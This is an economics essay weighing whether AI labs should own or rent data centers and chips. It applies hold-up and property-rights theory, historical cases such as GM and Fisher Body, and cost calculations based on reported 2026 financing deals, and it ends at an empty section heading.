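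Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, defined ownership solely as the right to exclude other people from an asset. In their example, a chef on a luxury yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the customer. An equal split gives the chef 80, less than the cost of learning. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef splits the 240 with the customer alone, gets 120, and learns the cuisine. Ownership should therefore sometimes go to a party that invests nothing, if someone else's investment is worthless without that party.

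Hart and Moore also concluded that assets should have the same owner if they are useless without each other, like the yacht's hull and galley, because a second owner would only add another person who could block a deal.

Economists call this approach the property-rights theory. Holmstrom (1999) argues in *The Firm As A Subeconomy* that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. A lab has many employees and shareholders, and the lab's ownership of a data center affects their incentives much less directly than owning the yacht affects the chef's.

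### Shortages and double markups

Firms also buy their suppliers to make sure they can get inputs when supply is short. Dennis Carlton's *Vertical Integration in Competitive Markets under Uncertainty* (1979) models firms that do not know how much they will sell. These firms make the inputs they will almost certainly need and buy the rest from others, who bear more of the risk that the inputs go unsold.

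Compute prices give a rough idea of where a lab might draw that line. Given the price gap Collins found between long and short contracts, a lab saves money by securing chips for the long term if it expects to need them more than about a quarter to a half of the time. Williamson points out that a long-term contract would serve Carlton's purpose just as well as ownership.

Bolton and Whinston (1993), in *Incomplete Contracts, Vertical Integration, and Supply Assurance*, found that when several buyers compete for a scarce input, integration eases concerns about supply for the buyer that integrates but may increase them for the rest. Suppose two labs want a host's last block of capacity, which would earn lab A 100 and lab B 140. If the host is independent and holds an auction, B wins at just over 100 and keeps almost 40. If A owns the host, it still gains by selling to B, but the two now bargain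 over a price between 100 and 140. If they split the difference, B pays 120 and keeps 20. B is worse off even though A is willing to sell, so B has less reason to develop the product that made the block worth 140.

Double markups are another reason to integrate, because they raise the price customers pay and reduce the firms' combined profit. Suppose that a lab sells 100 − *P* units of its service at a price of *P*, and that each unit uses compute that costs 20 to provide. One company owning both stages would charge 60, sell 40 units and earn 1,600. If the host and the lab are separate and each adds its own markup, the host charges the lab 60 and the lab charges its customers 80. They sell 20 units and earn 1,200 between them.

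Klein and colleagues note that a more detailed contract can solve this problem without a merger. Take-or-pay contracts partly solve it, because a lab that has to pay for capacity even if it goes unused has no reason to limit sales to save on compute.

### Repeated dealing as a substitute

Two firms that expect to do business for many years may treat each other fairly without a detailed contract. *The Economic Foundations of Supply Chain Contracting* (Krishnan and Winter, 2012) discusses such relationships, along with reputation, as alternatives to vertical integration. An unwritten agreement holds if each side would lose more in future business by breaking it than it would gain immediately.

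In the earlier example, the lab could gain up to 40 by holding up its host. Suppose that staying on good terms is worth 10 a year to the lab, and that it discounts future income at 10% a year. If it expects the relationship to last indefinitely, the future business is worth 100, so the lab has good reason to keep its word. If only five years remain, the business is worth about 38, and the lab can gain more by breaking the agreement. The host can foresee this and will be less trusting from the start. Klein and colleagues suggest that a company's wider reputation can help, because a firm that cheats one partner in the last year of their relationship loses business with others. This protection is weakest when a lab is close to running out of money, since it then has little future business to lose.

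Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, showed that ownership affects whether buyers and suppliers keep informal promises. An independent supplier may be tempted to break an agreement and sell to someone else. If the buyer owns the plant, its manager cannot do that, but the buyer can take the output and refuse to pay a promised bonus. A firm should therefore choose the arrangement in which both sides find it easier to keep their promises.

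### Where the theories disagree

The transaction-cost theory of Williamson and of Klein and colleagues predicts more integration as quasi-rents grow. In *On the Transaction Cost Determinants of Vertical Integration*, Whinston (2003) compared it with the property-rights theory and concluded that the extensive evidence for the transaction-cost theory does little to show whether the property-rights theory is right.

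The numerical example shows how the two theories' predictions can differ. If the joint value rises by 50, which the lab and the host receive only if they stay together, however much they invest, the quasi-rent also rises by 50. The two sides then have more to fight over, so the transaction-cost view predicts that integration becomes more likely. In the property-rights model, each side gets 25 of the extra money whoever owns the site, so neither changes its investment and renting is still better by 2.

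If each unit the host invests is instead worth 12 rather than 8, the quasi-rent rises again, but renting now gives 109.5 and ownership by the lab 103.5. The gap grows from 2 to 6 because the host's effort matters more, and ownership by the lab discourages it. Under the property-rights theory, which side should own the site therefore depends on how much each side's effort responds to ownership. On this view, the size of Anthropic's commitments would not be a reason for it to own data centers.

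The theories also differ on when the damage occurs. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson describes his own theory as being about how firms manage a contract after signing it, and groups property rights theory with theories about setting the right incentives beforehand. Williamson's theory is therefore more relevant to a lab that worries about years of disputes with its host, and Grossman and Hart's property rights theory is more relevant to one that worries its host will not try hard enough.

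### What the theories predict for compute

Some parts of a data center lose much more value than others if a lab leaves. Nvidia GPUs run most companies' models, so their owner can rent them to another customer or move them to another building. They become outdated within a few years, but that would happen with any tenant, so it gives the lab no extra bargaining power. Hold-up is therefore a weak reason to own GPUs. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are more specific because fewer potential users have suitable software. This may be one reason lenders wanted Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's TPU racks.

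A site and its power connection can't be moved, so they are specific to a place but not necessarily to one tenant. While compute is scarce, another lab might pay almost as much as the current one, so little of the host's investment is at risk. In a glut, the next-best offer could fall sharply. A lab is most likely to demand a lower rent when demand for AI is weak, which is also when the host has the fewest alternatives. The amount at risk, 40 in the example, could be close to zero in 2026 and much larger in 2030.

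The lab's exposure to hold-up depends on how easily it can move its code. In the property-rights example, suppose that portable software raises the lab's fallback return under renting from 4 to 8. Renting then gives 79.5 instead of 75.5, compared with 73.5 for ownership. Even when each unit of the lab's investment is worth 14, renting now gives 123.5, compared with 121.5 for ownership. Anthropic's ability to run its models on four families of chips can therefore provide some of the protection that ownership would give, but it is expensive because engineers have to keep the software working well on every family. Klein and colleagues count spending to improve one's bargaining position among the real costs of hold-up.

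| Layer | Value to others if the lab leaves | Prediction from specificity and hold-up | Prediction from property rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power connection | High in a shortage, possibly low in a glut | Ownership or a very long contract | One owner for both; the developer, if its effort to secure power matters most |
| Building and cooling | Lower if designed for one kind of rack | Long lease, or ownership if the design is unusual | Same owner as the land; the lab, if its own work depends on controlling the design |
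| Nvidia and AMD chips | High at first, falling with age | Renting or leasing | Ownership matters little |
| TPUs and Trainium chips | Fewer possible users | Longer contracts or guarantees | Ownership by the lab if it develops chip and model together |
| The lab's software | Depends on how portable it is | Portable code, or a long contract with a fixed price | Portable code makes owning the site less important |

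Hart and Moore's point about assets that depend on each other is a reason against splitting a site among many companies. At Lake Mariner, any company with rights over the buildings or the racks could delay an expansion or a change of use, though good contracts can reduce that power.

A direct lease falls between renting and owning, because it gives the lab a list of specific rights. Grossman and Hart accept that the power station in their example could buy the right to choose where the miners dig. They argue that ownership is better when there are many such rights and each matters in a different situation. A lab can probably list the decisions it cares about for a three-year lease, but probably not for a 20-year one.

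These theories offer much less guidance on whether a lab can afford to own anything. Williamson suggested in 1971 that investors demand higher returns as a company asks for more money, because a large, complex business is hard for them to monitor. He also described an entrepreneur who can keep long-term promises but cannot convince suppliers of this, and so makes the product in-house. That option is of little use to a lab whose lenders doubt its future revenue, because building its own data centers would take far more money up front than renting, and the lab would have to ask those same lenders for it.

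## What happened in other industries when firms brought supply in-house?

Economists can't observe the same company both owning a supplier and renting from it at the same time, so they compare different firms or different parts of one firm. Most of them study which suppliers a firm chooses to own. Fewer measure whether the firm did better afterwards, which is what an AI lab would most want to know. Even when firms did better, the result is hard to interpret, because a firm that expects to run a supplier badly usually won't buy it.

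### Car parts and coal

Carmakers make some parts and buy others, so they are a convenient test of the theory that specific investments lead to ownership. In *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, Monteverde and Teece (1982) studied 133 components of General Motors and Ford cars. They found that the carmakers were more likely to make a component themselves if it needed more engineering effort.

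Monteverde and Teece argued that a supplier learns things its competitors do not know when it helps develop a part before production starts. A carmaker that wants to replace that supplier must pay somebody else to learn them, so the supplier can ask for more money at the next contract. Monteverde and Teece called this an "exploitable first-mover advantage", in a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers* (2022).

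For an AI lab, the comparable know-how is keeping a hundred thousand chips working on one training run and fitting a model to a particular chip. If a cloud provider's engineers hold most of that know-how, leaving will be expensive for the lab. Google, Microsoft and Amazon can also use what they learn from serving a lab to improve their own models, a risk GM did not face with most parts makers. However, the statistical result does not show how much money GM and Ford saved by making parts themselves.

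Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities and found that the two sides signed longer contracts when their investments were more specific to each other. Some power stations stand next to a mine and have no cheap way to get coal from anywhere else, while others can buy from many mines by rail or barge.

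The direction of cause is uncertain in Joskow's data, because a utility that already plans to buy from one mine for 30 years may build a boiler that suits only that mine's coal. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, addressed this problem using the Clean Air Act Amendment of 1990, which changed utilities' coal buying for environmental reasons. Kacker compared how contracts changed where the law had an effect with how they changed elsewhere, and found broad support for what the theory predicts when investments become less specific to one trading partner.

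AI contracts follow the same pattern, with terms of up to 20 years for sites and power and about five years for chips. But a long commitment to particular chips is riskier than one to coal, because an accelerator may be worth little after five years, while coal does not become obsolete. A 20-year lease is also riskier for a lab than a 20-year coal contract was for a utility, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers can switch to a competitor, while utilities could usually pass fuel costs on to customers who had no other supplier.

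### The dispute over General Motors and Fisher Body

The best-known example of hold-up comes from the article by Klein, Crawford and Alchian. In 1919 GM agreed to buy its closed car bodies, the kind with a fixed roof, from Fisher Body for ten years. The price was Fisher's variable cost, such as wages and materials, plus 17.6%. In the version that became standard, demand for closed cars then jumped and Fisher exploited the formula. It could charge GM $117.60 for every $100 it spent on wages, but could not bill GM for machines. So it supposedly hired workers instead of buying machines, and built its plants far from GM's to earn 17.6% on the transport as well. GM ended this in 1926 by buying the company.

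Ronald Coase went back to the records in the 1990s. His paper *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000) showed that Fisher had put its new plants of 1922 and 1923 next to GM's, in Pontiac, St. Louis, Flint, Lansing and elsewhere. GM paid for at least one plant, in Tarrytown, New York. In a 1922 meeting Fred Fisher, the eldest of the six brothers who ran the company, suggested building body plants on Chevrolet's land and leasing them to Fisher Body. Coase found no evidence that Fisher deliberately used inefficient methods. By 1925 Fred and two other brothers sat on GM's board, and one of them ran Cadillac. GM would have been unlikely to give them these positions if they had been cheating it.

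In *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm* (2000), Benjamin Klein accepted most of the facts about the plants. He listed 14 assembly plants for 1919 to 1924, 12 of them near GM factories. He now argued that the contract had worked well until 1925, when GM's output rose by 42%, and by another 48% in 1926. GM wanted Fisher to build a large plant beside the Buick factory in Flint, but Fisher preferred to keep sending bodies from Detroit, 57 miles away. The contract had four years left, so Fisher risked having to negotiate new terms with GM while owning a plant that only GM could use. Klein thought this reluctance was reasonable, but argued that Fisher also used the contract to make GM pay for its cooperation.

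Alfred Sloan, GM's president when it bought the rest of Fisher, testified in an antitrust case in 1953, some 27 years after the purchase, that it was "a must".

The main weakness in Klein's revised account is that GM already owned 60% of Fisher. A voting trust had stopped GM from using those shares to control the company, but it expired in October 1924. *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (Freeland, 2000) points out that GM could then have outvoted the brothers on the Flint plant. The brothers' bonuses had also depended on GM's share price since 1924, so they gained little by overcharging GM. Freeland adds that two historians with access to papers that have since disappeared believed GM had dropped the 17.6% formula in 1924, though this is uncertain.

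Freeland thinks GM had other reasons to buy. It had begun to change its models every year, so it needed to design bodies and chassis together, and Fisher had to make new dies for every division at once. By February 1925 Chevrolet was losing sales because it was short of bodies, and it cut production that September. Meanwhile Fisher was expanding its plants to serve Chrysler. GM wanted all of Fisher's capacity, and above all it wanted to keep the Fisher brothers, whose knowledge it considered essential. It gave $136 million of its own shares for Fisher shares with a market value of $92.3 million.

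The documents therefore refute the story of the faraway plants. They do show a shortage and a quarrel in 1925 over who should pay for a plant built for a single customer, but it is harder to show that Fisher took advantage of either. *The Fable of Fisher Body* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, 2000) reads the same relationship as one of trust. Benjamin Klein later moved the hold-up back to 1922, in an article that the economist Peter Klein (2007) quotes in *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase*. In *Asset specificity and holdups* (2009), Benjamin Klein distinguishes between how a company threatens a hold-up, here by refusing to build next to GM, and how it carries one out, here by negotiating. A threat can indeed win better terms even if the plants then go up exactly where the customer wants them. But a list of plants would not reveal a hold-up of this kind, and such a hold-up is hard to reconcile with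 Klein's earlier statement that the contract worked well until 1925.

Other economists have kept the question open. In *Fisher Body revisited*, Roider (2006) built a property-rights model in which a jump in demand leads the two firms to merge, so Benjamin Klein's explanation is at least logically sound. Victor Goldberg, in an exchange that Peter Klein (2008) reports in *GM-Fisher*, challenged the assumption that the 1919 contract was legally enforceable. If it was not, Fisher could hardly have used it to trap GM.

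The 1925 shortage is more instructive for compute than the hold-up. GM owned most of its supplier, yet the supplier expanded for a competitor while GM ran short. A lab that rents from a cloud company could be in the same position today, except that the competitor may be the cloud company itself. Under the purchase agreement, GM's 60% stake gave it no control for five years, so whether a shareholding brings control depends on its terms.

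Ownership did not solve GM's problem with the brothers either, because they could still leave and GM could not own what they knew. In 1934 William du Pont described their threat to leave together as "almost a hold up", according to *The holdup game* (2020). Freeland concludes that the merger made GM more vulnerable to the brothers. A lab that bought a data center company would likewise get the buildings and contracts but would still have to persuade the engineers to stay.

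Coase's preferred example was A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that made car frames. GM was its main customer and much of its equipment suited only GM's cars, yet the two companies did business for decades without merging. Businessmen told Coase in 1932 that the customer could buy the specialized equipment and leave it in the supplier's factory. Anthropic does something similar when it leases TPU racks and puts them in buildings that other companies run. Those companies then have less to lose if Anthropic leaves, and Anthropic can, at least in principle, take the racks elsewhere.

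### Concrete, airlines and know-how

Cement and concrete provide some of the best evidence on what happens after firms integrate. Cement is the powder that goes into ready-mixed concrete, the material in trucks with spinning drums. *Cementing Relationships* (Hortaçsu and Syverson, 2007) uses US Census data on plants in both industries from 1963 to 1997. The Federal Trade Commission brought 15 cases against cement companies that had bought concrete firms in the 1960s, and every one ended with the cement company giving up concrete plants. The Commission relaxed its policy in 1985. Between 1982 and 1992, the share of cement sales from firms that also owned concrete plants rose from 49.5% to 75.1%.

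Hortaçsu and Syverson compared local concrete markets and followed each one over time. As integrated firms gained market share, prices fell, the quantity sold rose, and new firms entered at the same rate as before. They found little sign that integrated firms shut out their rivals. Integrated concrete plants were also more productive than others in the same market.

The productivity gain came from size and coordination and had little to do with cement. Concrete spoils quickly and builders order it at short notice, so a firm with several plants in one city can have a central office send each order to the plant best placed to fill it. Firms with many concrete plants but no cement plant were just as productive as integrated firms. More productive firms were also more likely to integrate. After Hortaçsu and Syverson accounted for productivity, most of the apparent effect of integration on prices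 and quantities disappeared.

Computing power, like wet concrete, can't be stored. A lab benefits from spreading its work over many sites, and it can do that with rented machines if its software is good enough, as Anthropic does across several suppliers. A lab that owned only one large site might use its chips less efficiently than one that rents in ten places. Cement differs from computing power in that a concrete firm could generally buy it from more than one kiln, so the study provides little evidence about how much a firm gains from owning supply in a severe shortage.

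Airlines provide better evidence of how ownership matters in emergencies. Large American airlines use smaller regional carriers to fly short routes into their hubs. Some own these carriers, and others hire independent ones. In a 2010 article, Silke Forbes and Mara Lederman compared delays and cancellations on the large airlines' own flights at the same airport on the same day. The airlines that owned their regional carriers did better, and their advantage grew in bad weather and at crowded airports.

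In a storm, an airline has to rearrange its schedule within minutes, and no contract can list every swap of planes and gates it might need. An independent regional carrier also has its own crews and costs to consider. Forbes and Lederman found earlier that airlines were more likely to own the regional carrier on routes where bad weather was common. Airlines do not own all their regional carriers because independent ones pay their staff less, and an owned carrier's employees tend to push for the parent airline's wages.

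A lab's equivalent of a storm is a cluster failure or a sudden doubling of demand, when it wants to move chips from training to serving customers immediately. It does not need to own the building to do this, because under a direct lease it already decides what runs on the machines. It depends on others mainly for repairs and extra capacity, and extra capacity is the hardest thing to get in a shortage.

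Firms may also integrate to share knowledge, whether or not they share goods. *Vertical Integration and Input Flows* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson, 2014) examined firms in American goods-producing industries that owned both a plant and another plant that could use its output. About half of the supplying plants reported no shipments to the firm's own downstream plants, which would make little sense if firms owned suppliers to secure their goods. The paper suggests that the firms were moving "intangible inputs" such as management skill, and it found that plants came to resemble their new owner after an acquisition.

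Something similar may happen at Google, where the knowledge shared between TPU designers and Gemini developers could be worth more than a guaranteed supply of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic can get some of that knowledge by hiring people and working closely with suppliers, without owning a chip company or a data center. But a supplier with its own models may learn from them in return. Factories in the American data seldom had that problem because their customers rarely competed with them.

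Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade's 2007 survey of several decades of such research found strong support for the prediction that firms integrate where investments are specific and tasks complex. They also concluded that integration that was profitable for the firm was usually good for consumers too. The survey covers firms that were free to choose whether to integrate, so it gives lawmakers a reason to be careful about forbidding ownership, but it doesn't show that a lab that has chosen to rent would do better by owning.

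### Dropbox leaves Amazon's cloud

Dropbox, which stores people's files online, kept most of them on Amazon's cloud for years. It then built its own storage system and by late 2015 had moved about 90% of its customers' data there. In its 2018 prospectus, Dropbox reported that its infrastructure costs fell by $39.5 million in 2016 and by a further $35.1 million in 2017, mainly because of the move. In 2016 it paid outside data center providers $92.5 million less, but its depreciation, facilities and support expenses rose by $53 million, offsetting about 57% of that saving.

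Dropbox still leased space for its machines in other companies' data centers, so the savings came from running its own hardware and software.

The conditions were also unusually favorable. The amount of data customers store grows steadily and is easy to predict, so Dropbox could buy almost exactly what it needed. Hard drives are commodities sold by several makers, and a five-year-old drive still stores files. An AI lab has to guess how many chips it will want two years ahead, and newer chips may make its purchase look expensive soon after delivery. Like the labs, Dropbox was leaving a supplier that competed with it, since Amazon also sold file storage. But the bill Dropbox cut in 2016 was less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

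Young companies usually have good reason to start with the cloud. Using census data on American manufacturing plants, Wang Jin and Kristina McElheran found that young plants that spent more on outside IT services, such as cloud computing, survived more often and were more productive. These services let a company start small and pay for more only when it needs it. Anthropic and OpenAI are young, but they have mostly given up this flexibility, since a company that must pay a cloud provider $11 billion a year for a decade has already taken on much of an owner's risk.

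### How AI companies' positions have changed since 2024

*On Labs and Fabs*, published by Tomás Aguirre in May 2024, was an early attempt to map ownership in the AI supply chain. Aguirre profiled 25 companies, examined the 300 possible pairs among them, and listed about 80 large mergers and acquisitions. Aguirre also recorded whether each company was at the frontier, behind it or absent at each of five stages of production, from the machines that print chips to the AI labs. Only Alphabet was at the frontier in chip design, cloud services and AI models at once. OpenAI and Anthropic each appeared at a single stage.

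Aguirre found that chip companies had grown mainly by winning customers and that labs and cloud companies were joined mostly by partnerships. Microsoft, for example, built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. The map's cloud column covers only companies that sell computing to other businesses, so it omits Meta, which had many data centers of its own. This limits the map's use for studying owning and renting.

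| Company | Position in May 2024, according to Aguirre | What had changed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Frontier in chips, cloud and models | Sells Anthropic compute worth at least $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft | Frontier in cloud and models, behind in chips | Supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic, and rents some GPUs from others |
| Amazon | Frontier in cloud, behind in chips and models | Supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic |
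| Meta | Frontier in models, behind in chips | Leases its Hyperion campus from a venture in which it holds 20% |
| xAI | Behind in models, absent elsewhere | Part of SpaceX; builds frontier models and rents chips to Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Frontier in models only | Has its own chip and a 20-year site lease |
| Anthropic | Frontier in models only | Leases chips and dedicated sites |
| Nvidia | Frontier in chips, behind in models | Backs OpenAI's lease and is buying a stake in the site's developer |

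The largest change is at xAI. Aguirre listed it only as a lab behind the frontier, but it now sells compute to one of its competitors. Companies that were not among the 25 on the map have also become important, including CoreWeave and the developers and investment funds that now own many of the buildings.

Aguirre suggested several reasons for the partnerships, without testing them. Labs wanted to be sure of enough compute for large training runs, companies wanted secrecy, and the market was too young to have an established way to trade on this scale. The last reason is somewhat weaker now that lenders, landlords and chip suppliers regularly use take-or-pay contracts, build-to-suit leases and credit guarantees for AI. The need for compute is as strong as ever, as Anthropic's expensive short-term deals in 2026 show.

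## Is it cheaper to own the data center than to rent it?

Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. Contracts of five years or more cost between a quarter and just under half as much, based on prices Collins compared. At those rates, the same capacity might have cost $1.3 billion to $2.4 billion, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $2 billion to $3 billion instead of losing $567 million. A lab can get that saving by renting for longer, without owning the data center. To find out whether owning would save more, it has to work out what its own data center would cost per year.

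### The yearly cost of $100 of chips

An owner pays for chips at the start and then uses them for several years. To compare that with rent, the owner can turn the price into equal yearly payments, as a bank does with a mortgage. If the equipment costs *K*, money costs *r* per year and the equipment lasts *n* years, the yearly payment is

*K* · *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

A lab that buys $100 of chips with capital that costs 9% a year and uses them for five years pays $25.71 a year. The table shows the same calculation for other rates and lifetimes.

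| Cost of money | Chips last three years | Chips last five years | Chips last seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $36.72 | $23.10 | $17.28 |
| 9% | $39.51 | $25.71 | $19.87 |
| 13% | $42.35 | $28.43 | $22.61 |

The rate matters even for a lab that borrows nothing. Cash spent on chips can't be spent on research, and shareholders in a young, risky company expect a high return, so 13% may be closer to the true cost of money raised by selling shares.

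A cloud company that raises money at 5% pays $23.10 a year for the same chips. It can therefore charge about 11% more than its capital cost before a lab that pays 9% would save by buying. That margin falls to just under 8% for chips that last three years, because interest has less time to build up, and rises to 37% for a building that lasts 20 years. Going by interest alone, a lab loses less by owning chips than by owning buildings, which it should leave to investors with cheap capital, such as Macquarie and GIC.

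The capital cost is only part of the bill. Adding power and operation gives the yearly cost of owning, and dividing that by the hours the lab actually uses gives the cost of a useful hour. Owning breaks even with hourly rental when

share of hours used = yearly cost of owning / (hourly rent × 8,760)

since a year has 8,760 hours. A lab that expects to use its chips more than that should own them, provided that the rent stays the same.

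### A gigawatt at late 2026 prices

A one-gigawatt site might cost $45 billion, which is within the range of recent estimates. If $30 billion goes to chips and networking that last five years, and $15 billion to land, building and plant that last 20, then at a 9% cost of capital the chips and networking cost $7.71 billion a year and the rest $1.64 billion. Electricity adds $1.3 billion, by Bernstein's estimate. If staff, repairs and other running costs come to another $1 billion, which is only a guess, the owner pays about $11.7 billion a year.

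Such a site would hold roughly 256,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. Each would cost its owner $5.19 per hour of use if it ran all year, and $8.65 if it ran 60% of the time. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the late November rental price of the B300, a GPU from Nvidia's previous generation, at $10.85 an hour. Even if a Vera Rubin GPU rented for no more than that, owning would be cheaper for a lab that used it at least 48% of the time.

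Few frontier labs rent by the hour, however, so contract prices are a better comparison. Collins collected several, including three involving the data center operator IREN. Under a five-year contract with IREN, Nvidia pays $18.2 million to $18.7 million per megawatt of power that reaches the computing equipment. The table converts that price to total power, using the usual ratio of 1.3. The other contracts may use either measure, which could change their figures by up to about a quarter.

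| Contract | Yearly rent per gigawatt | Owner's cost as a share of rent, five-year chips | Owner's cost as a share of rent, three-year chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | $40 billion | 29% | 39% |
| Three years, IREN's recent contracts | Over $20 billion | Under 58% | Under 79% |
| Five years, Nvidia's contract with IREN | $14.0 billion to $14.4 billion | 81% to 83% | 110% to 113% |
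| Five years, Nscale's average | $13.45 billion | 87% | 117% |
| Five years, IREN to Microsoft | $9.7 billion | 120% | 163% |

If short-term rents stayed at $40 billion throughout a five-year period, owning would be cheaper than renting on the shortest contracts for a lab that needs the site more than 29% of the time, or about a year and a half. Under a five-year take-or-pay contract, the lab pays for the whole period whether it owns or rents, so idle time doesn't affect the choice and the lab only has to compare the two yearly bills.

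Owning and renting cost similar amounts. If the chips last five years, owning costs 13% to 19% less than two of the three long contracts and more than the third, with Microsoft, whose low price may reflect older, cheaper chips or the company's excellent credit. Raising the cost of capital from 5% to 13% raises the owner's yearly cost from $10.4 billion to $13.0 billion. Cutting the chips' life from five years to three raises it more, from $11.7 billion to $15.8 billion, and makes every five-year contract cheaper than owning.

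### What the cloud company's margin pays for

A cloud company's operating margin is the share of its revenue left after running costs and depreciation, but before interest. Suppose a cloud company rented out the example site for $11.7 billion a year, the same amount a lab paying 9% would spend to own it. It would record $6.75 billion of depreciation and $2.3 billion of running costs, leaving an operating margin of about 22%. If its margin on plain rental is higher than that, renting costs the lab more than owning.

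The best published estimate of a margin on AI compute is much higher, but it covers a different service. Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* that Amazon earned an operating margin of about 55% on Bedrock, through which its cloud customers use Claude and other models. Anthropic is the legal seller of Claude on Bedrock and records the revenue, while Amazon collects a fee for the machines and a share of the sales.

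For that money, Anthropic gets access to Amazon's existing customers through Bedrock, and compute without a five-year commitment to pay, so Amazon carries the risk of idle machines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say margins on ordinary rental are significantly lower, but give no figure. They also note that Oracle's and CoreWeave's cloud profits had disappointed investors. A lab may therefore save little by buying machines instead of renting them the ordinary way.

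A company that owns its building still pays the chip designer's profit, which is included in the price of each rack. Amazon and Google can avoid some of that cost because they design their own accelerators. Bernstein estimated in October that a whole site using the cheapest accelerator would cost 12% less than one using Nvidia's chips, a larger saving than the 11% that cheap borrowing takes off the cost of chips. A lab may therefore save more by designing its own chip than by owning its data center.

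### What lenders and suppliers charge a lab

The 5% rate in the example is an assumption about a large cloud company, but the rates for Anthropic come from actual deals. Epoch AI studied nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's program, which Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for TPU racks and $15.2 billion for five sites that will supply 1.43 gigawatts to computing equipment. The Lake Mariner debt has a 7.75% interest rate, even though Google has promised to step in if the tenant defaults.

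The chip debt was cheaper. Broadcom guarantees $24 billion of it, which pays 5.75%, and another $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. Together they average about 6.2%. The remaining $6 billion pays one percentage point above the yield on American government bonds. Repaying the whole $34.5 billion in equal payments over five years would take about $8.2 billion a year at 6.2%, or $8.9 billion at 9%.

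Anthropic, which rents the racks from their owner, therefore pays almost as little for its chips as the cloud company in the example, whose advantage shrinks from 11% to about 3%. But Broadcom, which sells the hardware, can recover the cost of its guarantee in the price of the racks. It could owe up to $29 billion under that guarantee.

The lenders limit their risk by releasing money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the amount they have at risk never greatly exceeds the value of the equipment they could seize. They have since agreed to provide more funding. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund another company to buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Broadcom has again agreed to absorb losses if Anthropic defaults.

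Anthropic can also postpone some of its chip rent. Under an agreement from March 31, 2026, Broadcom committed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, or written promises to pay later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that the notes can only cover the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom for leased equipment, so Broadcom hands over no cash.

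The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "breach period." Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of paying it. After five years, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to $1.56 billion at 9%, or $1.90 billion at 13%. If Anthropic used the full $42 billion, the first year's interest at 9% would add about $3.9 billion to its debt.

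A 9% rate is only half a point above what outside investors wanted for the riskiest part of the chip debt, so it looks close to a market rate for lending to Anthropic in spring 2026. But the agreement does not show the full cost of Broadcom's credit, because Anthropic redacted the price of the chips. Google and Amazon have also offered Anthropic money with conditions.

Postponing rent makes sense for a company whose revenue is growing by half every quarter, because the payment will be a smaller share of its revenue next year. If growth stops, Anthropic will owe the postponed rent, with interest, on top of its current rent when it is least able to pay. A guarantee shifts the risk of nonpayment to Broadcom.

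In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute, but its evidence came from deals made in favorable conditions. Anthropic warns that some of its partners depend on outside loans and that, if credit tightens, their capacity could arrive late, shrink or cost more, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026).

### How long the chips keep their value

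The cost model depends most on its assumption of a five-year chip life, which is contested. Kshirsagar and Chen (2025), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, argue that AI chips last only one to three years, while the companies that own them spread the cost over five or six. They cite an unnamed Google engineer who said that GPUs running at 60% to 70% of capacity physically survive one to two years, and three at most. Their economic reason is that Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as the H100 of two years earlier, so the older chip costs about five times as much per unit of output.

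However, the rental price of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, rose in the week to November 28, 2026, according to EconoTimes. So these chips can't all fail physically by their third year, and a faster successor does not make a chip worthless while compute is short. Amazon writes its servers off over five years, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say is the shortest period of any large cloud company.

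How long old chips stay in use depends on whether chips or power connections are scarcer. If chips are scarcer, an old one is worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity costs. If power connections are scarcer, each old chip uses capacity that a new one could use to do several times the work, so the owner may scrap it while it still makes money. Both were scarce in 2026. As the supply of chips catches up, power may become the tighter limit, and owners could then replace chips sooner even if demand doesn't fall.

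If a rented chip breaks in its third year, the cloud provider usually has to replace it. But if the chip still works but is outdated, a lab with a five-year take-or-pay contract keeps paying the same rent. At $25.71 a year for five years, chips that are useful for only three years effectively cost the lab $42.85 per useful year.

If Kshirsagar and Chen are right, a contract of three years or less is a bargain whenever the cloud company has based its price on a five-year life, and the cloud company's shareholders would lose money on the remaining years. IREN's three-year contracts cost over $20 million per megawatt a year, while five-year contracts cost $9.7 million to $18.7 million. This suggests that sellers already charge for much of this risk.

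### The price of staying flexible

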